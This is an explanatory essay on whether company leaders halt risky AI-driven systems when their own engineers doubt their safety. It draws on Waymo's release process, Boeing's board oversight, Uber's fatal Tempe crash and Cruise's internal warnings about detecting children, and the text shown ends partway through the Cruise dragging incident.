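# Would a company's leaders stop a risky AI project when its own engineers doubt its safety, and can outsiders tell?

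## What does it mean to ask whether a company would stop a risky AI project?

Some companies now run AI systems that can injure or kill people, and their executives mostly decide whether to keep those systems running. Self-driving cars are the clearest example, because they already carry passengers on public roads. AI laboratories face a similar decision each time they release a general-purpose model. In both industries, engineers sometimes think their employer is going ahead too early. Everyone else then has reason to care whether the executives listen, and whether outsiders can tell if they do.

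Suppose an engineer works at a company whose driverless cars already operate in a city. She concludes from recordings of near misses that the system will sooner or later hit someone crossing the road at night, and she tells her managers. The executives look at the same recordings, weigh them against millions of miles driven without incident, and decide that the service is safe enough to continue. A man who knows nothing of this has to decide whether to ride in one of the cars.

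The invented scene has real counterparts. In Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, nine former labellers of driving video and a former engineer said the company's self-driving system still struggled to stop for school buses. Executives were then calling it up to ten times safer than human drivers.

The engineer's situation raises the question of whether the leaders would halt if staff voiced serious doubts. The answer depends on how those particular people would behave, and it could be yes even at a company where nobody has ever had such a doubt. The passenger has to work out what he can conclude from the fact that the cars are still running.

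People tend to answer the passenger's question by guessing the answer to the engineer's. "They wouldn't let it on the road if it weren't safe" is a claim about the company's leaders, and it is only as reliable as their willingness to stop a dangerous system. In a made-up example, 900 of 1,000 companies have sound systems, and the other 100 have systems with a serious danger that their engineers have found. The passenger can't tell the companies apart, so he starts with a 10% chance that his car comes from a dangerous one. If leaders halt 90 of the dangerous systems and none of the sound ones, 10 dangerous systems remain in service alongside 900 sound ones, and seeing a car in service should lower his estimate to about 1%. If leaders halt only 10 of the dangerous systems, 90 remain, and his estimate should fall only to about 9%.

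Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between those figures. They see the systems that companies release but hear about few that executives refused to release. A halted project is also hard to interpret, because companies stop projects for other reasons, such as running out of money or losing a permit from a regulator.

Passengers can judge from their own rides. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes, but one bad trip doesn't show a rider how often the same thing happens across a fleet. Engineers are better placed to judge, though perhaps less so than they think. At Tesla, managers controlled access to the footage so that each employee saw only the clips assigned to them and might not know of the worst failures, according to Reuters interviews relayed in Infobae's *Todos hemos visto cómo falla*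 (2026). Insiders may therefore overestimate or underestimate how common a failure is, even when they are right about what they saw.

### Who is driving, and where

"Driving system" can mean either driver assistance or an automated driving system (ADS). Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises and stays responsible. An ADS does the whole driving task within set conditions. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5.

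On SAE's scale, Levels 0 to 2 support a driver. A Level 1 car might keep itself centred in its lane or hold its distance from the car ahead, while a Level 2 car does both at once. SAE (2021) explains in its chart of the levels that the person behind the wheel is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". From Level 3 upwards, the system drives while it is engaged. A Level 3 feature, such as one that handles traffic jams, can still ask the human to take over. A Level 4 feature does not need to, so a local driverless taxi may have no steering wheel. Level 5 would do the same everywhere and in all conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, makes the same distinction between Levels 2 and 3. In a Federal Register notice, it defines automated driving systems as those that perform the driving task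 "without any expectation of an attentive human driver".

A car's automation level describes who has to watch the road, not how well the car drives, and one model can have some versions that need a person to watch and others that don't. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, normally has no steering wheel or pedals. The versions that do have them are usually engineering or test vehicles and operate at Level 2, according to the company's guide for emergency services, as described in UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*.

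The distinction between driver assistance and a robotaxi changes what the engineer has to argue. If her system is driver assistance, the executives can reply that the driver is there to catch its mistakes. She then has to show both that the software makes mistakes and that a driver who has watched it perform perfectly for an hour may not react in time. The executives can't give that reply about a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, unless the company employs safety operators to watch the cars and intervene.

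Any automated system below Level 5 is also designed to work only on certain roads and at certain speeds, in certain weather and at certain times of day. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. The Cybercab guide, for instance, describes a broad domain that includes highways, urban and rural roads, different times of day, and moderate rain, fog or snow. A safety objection often concerns one part of the domain, as the worry about people crossing at night does, and leaders can sometimes remove that part and keep the rest.

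### Four kinds of halt

Leaders who take the engineer seriously have several things they can do short of closing the company's doors:

- Refuse a release. A new software version does badly in night-time tests, and the executives keep it off the road.
- Narrow the conditions of use. The cars stop taking passengers after dark.
- Suspend operation. The whole fleet stays in the depot until engineers have found the cause of a collision.
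- Cancel the programme. The company gives up developing the system.

Cancelling a project throws away the whole investment, and a company that has promised investors self-driving cars may lose much more. If the company narrows the project instead, for example by not running the cars at night, it loses only the revenue from those hours and can reverse the decision later. Narrowing can also fully resolve the engineers' objection, if their concern was about driving at night. Leaders may therefore act on warnings regularly without ever cancelling a project, and a count of cancelled projects would miss those decisions.

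The opposite mistake is to count any restriction as stopping the project. If the engineer doubts that the system reliably recognises pedestrians, keeping the cars off motorways would stop some of the driving, but it wouldn't address the doubt, because the cars would still be on streets with pedestrians.

### Why the decision is largely the company's

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can put a car on the market. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) explains that the US relies on self-certification instead. The manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the car before sale. Under section 30115 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, however, nobody may issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", they have reason to know that it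 is false or misleading in a material respect.

The certificate covers only minimum performance standards (NHTSA, 2020) for things such as brakes, mirrors and lamps. No standards yet exist for how well an automated vehicle drives. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that the agency waited until July 2026 to announce a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first ones. A company could therefore honestly certify a car that fails to notice people crossing at night.

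Tesla's Cybercab tests how far a company can take self-certification. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with self-certified cars that have no brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine, among other things, how far Tesla had relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose car also has no steering wheel, instead petitioned for an exemption and received one in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Such exemptions allow at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, while self-certification has no such limit.

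NHTSA then sent Tesla 21 requests about the certification. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported that the company's public response was a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information, meaning material a company gives a regulator but wants withheld from the public. At that point the agency had not said that the car fails any standard. Tesla's reasoning may turn out to be sound, but the passenger in Austin cannot check it.

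The company's freedom is not total. Some states add their own conditions, and California requires several permits. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists writing standards, investigations and recalls among NHTSA's responsibilities, but the federal agency mostly acts once cars are in traffic. On 8 July 2026, for example, it wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other first responders (quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). By then the cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances.

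Before a release, the executives' decision depends heavily on the quality of the argument they are given. In safety-critical industries, this is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that a safety case informs "go/no go" decisions and that the system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

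Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would require manufacturers to complete a safety case for each version of an automated driving system and give it to the government on request. The draft still keeps self-certification, so no official would approve the safety case before the cars are released.

### What kind of doubt?

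An engineer who tells her managers "it isn't safe" could mean several things, and a sensible response to one can be useless for another.

She may have found a defect, meaning that the car does a particular thing wrong and she can show a recording of it. NHTSA (2016) considers a vulnerability in automated safety technology a safety-related defect when it poses an unreasonable risk, and manufacturers must notify NHTSA of such defects. The remedy is to repair the fault, and to narrow or suspend the service until the repair works. Executives who disagree with her have to argue that the fault is rarer than she thinks or that the risk is reasonable.

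An engineer may instead object that a safeguard is missing. The driving software could be as good as the company claims, but nothing catches its errors. Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, reported on a lawsuit that accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis, though this is so far only an allegation. If an objection like that is correct, the company can hire more operators or run fewer cars. Both are much simpler than fixing a flaw in the software, so refusing to do either is probably stronger evidence about the leaders than a slow repair is.

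Insufficient evidence is harder to argue about, because the engineer cannot point to anything that has gone wrong, only say that nobody has tested the system enough to know. More testing is the obvious answer, and the dispute is over what the cars should do in the meantime. Under the assumption that Buhl and colleagues describe, her doubt is enough to refuse a release, because the company has not yet made its argument that the system is safe. An executive who replies "show me that it's dangerous" has moved the burden of proof onto her. When a system is already on the road, an executive can easily do this without noticing, because each week without an incident feels like proof of safety even when the dangerous situation is too rare to have come up.

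Finally, the two sides may agree on every measurement and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which allows for some harm. Almost any fleet that drives far enough will hit someone. The executives in the opening scene could accept the engineer's prediction and answer that human drivers would have hit more people over the same distance, and no further test would settle that disagreement. It helps if the company has committed to a number beforehand. In a sketch of a safety case for an advanced AI model, Buhl and colleagues call the risk unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An engineer can hold her employer to a figure like that, even if some people think it too lax or too strict. It is much harder to hold a company to terms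 such as "sufficient" and "appropriately", which the draft bill in Congress used. Sidley points out that reasonable manufacturers and regulators may differ on them.

The engineer and her managers may not agree on which doubt they are discussing. She may believe she has reported a defect, while they think she is asking for more caution than the business can afford and respond to that request. If the story becomes public, the passenger will probably read that an employee "raised safety concerns", which could describe any of the four doubts.

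## Who inside a company can stop a driving system?

An engineer with any doubt about safety needs someone with the authority to act on it, and outsiders usually can't tell who that is. In *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024) explain that they could not base their release procedure for research vehicles on carmakers' procedures, because carmakers keep those internal. The best documented procedure belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which claims in *Safe to Deploy* to be the first developer to share this much detail about its safety processes. Waymo's staff wrote its papers, so the papers show how the company intends to make decisions, but outsiders can't use them to check how it actually made them.

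### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo requires a formal decision before it uses new software, makes a major hardware change, removes the safety operators from its cars or significantly expands the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive themselves (Waymo, 2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

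Waymo sets targets for its driving system before anyone has results. Each evaluation method has an owner, an expert who recommends how well the system must do. The Safety Framework Steering Committee, made up of senior technical and management leaders, turns these recommendations into proposed targets, which the Safety Board approves with or without changes. Once a release candidate is ready, each owner writes and presents a report on how it did. The Steering Committee considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision.

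The reports cover twelve criteria:

1. System safety: whether engineers have looked for hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those that exceed a set level of risk.
2. Cybersecurity: how hard it would be to attack the service, and how much damage an attack could do.
3. Verification and validation: whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement, and how risky any failures are.
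4. Collision avoidance testing: how the system copes when another road user creates a conflict, compared with a reference driver. Waymo uses a model of someone who is unimpaired and watching the danger.
5. Predicted collision risk: expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers.
6. Impeded progress: how often the cars stop or slow down improperly, or get stranded.
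7. Rules of the road: how well the system obeys traffic law.
8. Vulnerable road users: how it behaves around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
9. High-severity assessment: how it performs in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often engineers still discover new ones.
10. Conservative severity estimates: whether engineers have dealt with the known bugs, judging each by the worst harm it could plausibly do.
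11. Risk management: whether managers have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" and are resolving it on time.
12. Field safety: whether the company can spot new dangers in the running fleet and respond, if necessary by suspending the service.

The engineer's recordings of near misses would be relevant to Waymo's safety assessments. Waymo's prediction of collision risk uses near collisions as well as actual ones, and its review of vulnerable road users covers notable events involving pedestrians.

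Missing one target doesn't automatically block a release, because no criterion outranks the others and the reviewers combine all twelve into a qualitative judgement. This approach is defensible because an indicator can fail for a reason that has little to do with danger, and Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can yet add up such different risks into a single number. But it also gives executives who want to launch room to explain a bad result away. Favarò and colleagues mention in a footnote that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted an active one, but they give no details of either.

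The Safety Board can also approve a release with conditions. It can exclude denser fog from the operational design domain, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or shift more of the driving to cities the company understands better. These conditions are useful, but they don't all address the same concern. Suppose, for illustration, that the fault the engineer found causes one collision every ten million miles. If the fleet drives ten million miles a month, capping it at one million would reduce these collisions from about one a month to about one every ten months, but the risk on each trip would stay the same.

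Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the twelve criteria aren't sufficient on their own, because the criteria depend on processes, resources and tools that the paper doesn't cover. They also expect the methods to keep changing. They leave out the numerical targets because they think industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That may be reasonable, but readers learn only what Waymo measures, not what result would make it stop.

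### Who could say no?

Waymo's Safety Board is a group of managers, separate from the board of directors that oversees a company for its stockholders. In 2020 its members were executives from Safety, Engineering and Product. Neither paper's account of governance explains how they vote, or whether they vote at all. What Waymo has published is compatible with any of three arrangements, which would give Safety different amounts of power. If each department had one executive on the board and the majority decided, Engineering and Product could outvote Safety. If all three had to agree, Safety would have a veto. If the chief executive could overrule them, the Safety Board would only give advice.

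It is also unclear whether anyone independent of the launch goal takes part in the decision. The executives from Engineering and Product are responsible for building the system and getting it to customers. The Safety executive is the most likely to be independent, but works for the same company, and the papers don't cover who sets that person's pay or can dismiss them. Waymo does keep the people who write its safety case separate from those who developed or ran its evaluation methods, and another internal reviewer checks the document for bias. These people test whether the procedure is sound, but Favarò and colleagues don't describe them as having a vote on a release. An outside audit, like the one by the testing company TÜV SÜD, doesn't give the auditor a vote either.

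Waymo lists several channels through which anyone at the company can report a safety issue. On-call engineers review urgent reports day and night and can restrict all or part of the fleet. A committee from Safety, Engineering, Product, Operations and Legal reviews incoming information and decides whether to act, and issues that need senior management go to the Safety Board. Stopping cars already on the road therefore seems to require less seniority than approving a release. This is sensible, because losing a few hours of service to a mistaken halt is less serious than the death a mistaken release could cause. But neither paper describes an appeal process for engineers whose reports the committee rejects, or identifies who can lift a restriction.

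Waymo has restricted and paused parts of its own service over safety problems. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected a flooded road and drove on at reduced speed. The company narrowed the conditions in which its whole fleet could operate the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In May it paused freeway rides to improve how the cars handled construction zones and flooding. A spokesperson called such pauses "proactive decisions" in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

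Waymo's cars were back on freeways by November, when three of them entered a closed construction area. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred them from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" in a statement quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway service in its other markets only after that ban, The Standard's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports. So the company could stop the service in May, but it also let service resume before its cars reliably stayed out of construction zones. The news reports don't identify who inside Waymo decided to stop the service in May or to resume it.

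### Other ways to arrange it

A company could instead rely on a chief safety officer who reports to the chief executive. Waymo has one, Mauricio Peña, but doesn't explain in its papers whom he reports to. Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety organisation before its fatal crash in 2018. More detail is available about the aircraft maker Boeing, because its stockholders sued after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Zurn (2021), in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, set out the facts as the stockholders alleged them, along with documents from the company. The allegations were never tested at trial.

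According to that account, Boeing's chief engineer oversaw the safety of its products and reported to the chief executive. An officer in that position has to raise objections with their own boss. One remedy is a second reporting line to the directors. Boeing's chief compliance officer had one, to the board's Audit Committee, but it didn't help because her risk update in December 2018, after the first crash, still did not list product safety as a compliance risk.

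Companies can also ask outsiders for advice. Loba and colleagues did this in UNICARagil, a German research project that built four automated prototypes and demonstrated them on a test track in 2023. An independent certification agency observed tests, reviewed the safety work and recommended for or against each release, and a committee inside the project then decided. Every developer had to sign off on their own component and record its known limitations. Outside reviewers have less to gain from a launch than the people who built the system, but they only advise. Loba and colleagues also warn against releasing a vehicle solely because an outside assessor approves. Their project had no robotaxi service to sell, so it doesn't show how a company would treat an unwelcome recommendation.

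Finally, a chief executive can decide alone. In August 2011, Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX and gave the chief executive, James McNerney, full authority to settle its final specifications, build it and deliver it without further board approval. Three people at the meeting said no director asked whether fitting larger engines to the old design would affect safety. A single decision-maker can halt a programme quickly and is clearly accountable if he doesn't, but an engineer who fails to persuade him has no one else inside the company to appeal to. This is most worrying when the chief executive gains personally from the launch, which is why Elon Musk's authority and pay matter at Tesla.

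### What do the directors have to do?

In principle, the directors can overrule any of these executives. How closely directors must oversee the company depends on the law of the state where it is incorporated. Boeing and many other large US companies are incorporated in Delaware.

Directors of a Delaware corporation must make a good-faith effort to oversee it. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, as restated in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), directors act in bad faith if they completely fail to set up any reporting or control system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Stockholders who think directors have breached this duty can sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit.

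*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings did not mention them. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. A lower court dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside audits, and managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The court thought the stockholder's real complaint was that the monitoring had worked badly. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so food safety was central to its survival, and the complaint supported an inference that the directors had no system of their own for monitoring food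 safety.

The court applied the same reasoning to aircraft in the Boeing case. No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. The company had an internal Safety Review Board, but mid-level managers handled the concerns it received, and it had no link to the directors. The stockholders also alleged that the directors had ignored warning signs between the two crashes, as The D&O Diary (2021) explains. Zurn allowed both claims to proceed. The case then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

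These were unusual successes. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and later Delaware courts have repeated the phrase. Stockholders have to plead detailed facts before any trial and show that a majority of the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. The lower court dismissed the Blue Bell stockholder's separate claim against two executives because he had cast doubt on directors holding seven of the fifteen votes and needed eight. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because it doubted the impartiality of one more director. Still, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the ruling in a series of recent cases in which directors faced possible personal liability after product safety disasters, so directors of a robotaxi company have some reason to worry.

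Even a successful claim would not establish that the company should have halted, because the directors' duty is to monitor, and they can do that and still make the wrong decision. Suppose a robotaxi company's directors receive regular safety reports, listen to the engineer's concerns about pedestrians at night and approve the service anyway. If they acted in good faith, they have probably done what *Caremark* requires, even if she turns out to be right. These suits protect the company and its stockholders, so anyone the car injures would need a different claim.

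Directors may also find it hard to overrule a chief executive. In February 2016, after the listeria outbreak, Blue Bell's board voted to remove its chief executive, Paul Kruse, as chairman. He threatened to resign, and in a second vote all but two directors voted to reinstate him.

### What would make a power to stop credible?

An engineer who doubts a driving system's safety needs to know who can keep the cars off the road and who, if anyone, can overrule that decision. She can't know either if the company simply assigns the decision to "leadership". Waymo's on-call engineers are a good model for a fleet already on the road, because their role explicitly includes the power to restrict the fleet. A company should be equally clear about who can restart the service. Otherwise, a manager with a launch date to meet could reverse the halt the next day.

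Whoever has the power to stop a driving system also needs criteria fixed in advance. Executives who choose the pass mark after seeing the results can always choose one that the system passes. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. The UNICARagil team decided early in development which documents each stage of release would require, so that it could trace a delay to a particular piece of missing evidence. The team found it difficult to decide how much to require, because too much delayed the testing of new functions and too little would have left the committee without enough evidence to decide.

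Boeing's 737 MAX shows why engineers need a way to take objections past their line manager. The plane had software that pushed its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In 2013 engineers proposed a feature that would have detected false readings from that sensor, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. The software pushed the plane's nose down in both crashes. The engineers' concern needed to reach someone who was not responsible for the budget, but Boeing's Safety Review Board could not take it to the directors.

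The company should also record each objection, including who heard it and why they overruled it. This makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody warned them, and it protects those who listened and had good reasons to continue. Boeing gave its stockholders more than 630,000 pages of records before they sued, and Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that if those pages contained nothing in the directors' favour on a point, nothing existed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore urges directors to document their safety oversight in records they can hand over. Delaware law gives stockholders a right to demand such records, but it doesn't give passengers that right.

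## What did Uber and Cruise do with their own staff's warnings?

Staff at Uber and at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave written warnings before each company's worst crash. Neither company took its cars off the road in response. Uber's executives apparently changed nothing in the five days before a test car killed someone. Cruise took a partial precaution against one of the dangers its staff had found. Outsiders know an unusual amount about both companies because reporters obtained internal documents and investigators later examined the crashes.

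### The email at Uber

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations group of Uber's self-driving unit, warned in an email that the software was dangerous and that Uber had not properly trained its safety operators. He sent the email to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit; Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software; and five other executives and lawyers. The public learned of it nine months later from The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

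He backed this up with figures. MyJoyOnline quotes him as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He also wrote that safety operators had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

Miller was just as worried about how his colleagues treated incidents. After an Uber car nearly caused a crash in November 2017, he wrote a report and urged the team to investigate. Packt reports that he was told "incidents like that happen all of the time". He also described a car driving several metres along a sidewalk, and said colleagues "essentially ignored" the incident until he spoke up. Miller, who had worked at Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), wrote in a passage quoted by Gizmodo that he would not have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its entire fleet for weeks over the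 same behaviour.

Miller asked Uber to change the programme, not cancel it. According to Packt, he proposed putting two people in every car again, running 85% fewer cars and giving staff the power to ground the fleet. MyJoyOnline adds that he wanted Uber to stop testing after every accident and review incidents immediately. Most of these changes would have limited the testing or improved its supervision, and Uber could have reversed any of them later.

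Reportedly, none of the executives replied. Miller's superior told him that the team would review the issue, and Miller left for another job soon after sending the email. The Information later checked his claims with 15 former and five current Uber employees, so they were probably not just the unusual views of one disgruntled employee.

### How closely did the warning match the crash?

On the night of 18 March, five days after the email, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road, away from a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, set out the causes in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

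The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid violent stops for false alarms and give the safety operator time to take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

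The safety operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three of Uber's failures to the unit's inadequate safety culture. The unit had over 1,000 staff but no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. NTSB also listed as factors Arizona's weak oversight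 of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

Miller's warning matched these findings best on supervision. Uber had cameras pointed at its safety operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Using a phone while operating a car was a firing offence under Uber's rules, but the company dismissed only nine and gave the other nine more training. Miller had complained that repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal. "Rarely" may be too strong for nine out of 18, but he was right that Uber didn't enforce its rules consistently.

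He was also right about the second operator. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another noted what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as Cruise, used two operators. The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more to do.

Miller's complaint about training fits the crash less well. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and driven that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched recordings of her before the crash, so closer supervision would probably have helped more than extra training.

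In the published accounts, the email's warning about the software is general. They don't mention the changing labels, the one-second delay or Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's driving system was engaged. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

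Miller's collision figures are also hard to reconcile with Uber's records. Damage nearly every other day would mean about a dozen incidents in February alone, but Uber recorded only 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the fatal crash. Those records covered only cars in autonomous mode, however, and Miller blamed operators as well as technology, so he may have counted damage from manual driving too. In 33 of the 37 cases, another vehicle hit the test car, but the test car could still have contributed to the crash. In 25 of those, it was hit from behind, which is more likely when a car brakes for no obvious reason.

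Overall, Miller didn't predict how the software would fail, but he identified the missing safeguards that should have protected people when it did.

### What could Uber have done in five days?

Uber could not have fixed the driving system in five days. It had switched off Volvo's braking partly because the two companies' radars could interfere, and solving that took engineering work. Uber later simulated the crash with software that could have prevented it, but that software dated from September, six months after the crash.

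But Uber could have put a second person back in each car almost immediately. It employed 254 safety operators in Tempe for 40 cars, so it could have paired them up and driven fewer hours. Supervisors could have started watching the footage they already had. Leaders could also have suspended testing, as they did the day after Herzberg died.

Nobody can be sure that a second operator would have saved the pedestrian, but the NTSB thought one could have spotted the danger and would have reminded the driver of her responsibilities. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder for the driver to watch a television show for a whole shift.

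In the executives' defence, promising to review a broad set of complaints isn't an unreasonable response within five days. But they can be blamed for continuing to test in the same way during the review, when Miller had suggested precautions whose only drawback was some lost testing time. If the account of his November report is accurate, people at Uber had had four months to reconsider how they handled incidents.

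### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads at all its sites on 19 March. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, but at the time of the NTSB's report it was still limiting its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

By then Uber had adopted much of what Miller had asked for. Two people sat in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Any employee could report a concern and request that testing stop. Uber also set up a separate safety department under someone with long experience in safety. The company said its internal safety review after the crash had included the information in Miller's email (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have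 Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*).

The engineers made changes too, removing the one-second delay and programming the system to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They also changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on. The interference had been a real problem, but Uber was evidently able to solve it within nine months once it had a strong enough reason.

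### Cruise's documents about children

On 6 November 2023 The Intercept reported on internal safety assessments in which Cruise staff had recorded that the company's driverless cars struggled to detect large holes in the road and to recognise children in some situations. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* (2023) describes the findings and the company's reply.

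Staff worried that the cars might drive too fast at crosswalks or near children, and they lacked data on how the cars would handle various situations involving children. In one assessment they wrote that, based on simulations, they could not rule out that a driverless car "might have struck the child". In a test drive, a car avoided running into a child-sized dummy but hit it with its mirror at 28 mph.

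As a precaution, Cruise ran fewer driverless cars during the day, according to The Intercept. This was a sensible first step, because children are more often outside in daylight and the cars would encounter fewer of them. But it didn't protect a child who stepped in front of a car. To remove the danger while they worked on the problem, Cruise's leaders would have had to keep driverless cars away from places where children were likely to be, or put safety operators back in them.

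Cruise's spokesperson, Erik Moser, argued that the company's critics had confused detection, which is registering that an object is there, with classification, which is identifying what it is. He said Cruise's cars had always detected children and would avoid any obstacle they detected, however they classified it.

The crash in Tempe shows why this answer is incomplete. Uber's car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict her path because it didn't identify her correctly. Cruise's system was newer and may have been much better at predicting the paths of things it hadn't identified. Still, a driver who sees a small child on the kerb slows down before the child moves, and a driving system needs to recognise the child to do the same.

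Moser also said that Cruise had already made fixes for each reported situation. Cruise told reporters that it could not share its internal test data, so nobody outside the company could confirm his claim.

Moser's third reply was that some tests went beyond the conditions in which Cruise could operate on public roads, and that the car that hit the dummy was going faster than Cruise's cars were allowed to drive anywhere. Testing beyond the permitted conditions is good practice because it shows engineers how much margin they have. But in 2021 the Department of Motor Vehicles announced that Cruise could carry passengers in San Francisco at up to 30 mph. The 28 mph test seems to fall within that limit, unless Moser meant a lower one that Cruise had set itself.

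Finally, he said that the findings came from tests and simulations, not from experience on the road. But regulators were already investigating how the cars behaved around real pedestrians. 404 Media reported that NHTSA was examining four incidents, including one in which a video showed a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing. Three weeks after The Intercept's story, NHTSA sent *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), asking for more information about allegations that the cars might not be "exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians". The video shows that the staff's worry was not confined to simulations, though it can't establish that the car failed to recognise the children.

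Cruise also pointed out that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in their first million driverless miles. Both claims could be true, because children are a small part of what a car encounters over a million miles. A car could be safer than human drivers on average and still be less safe than them around children.

### The dragging, and what regulators heard

Cruise was already in trouble over a crash involving an adult when the public read about the warnings concerning children. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it.

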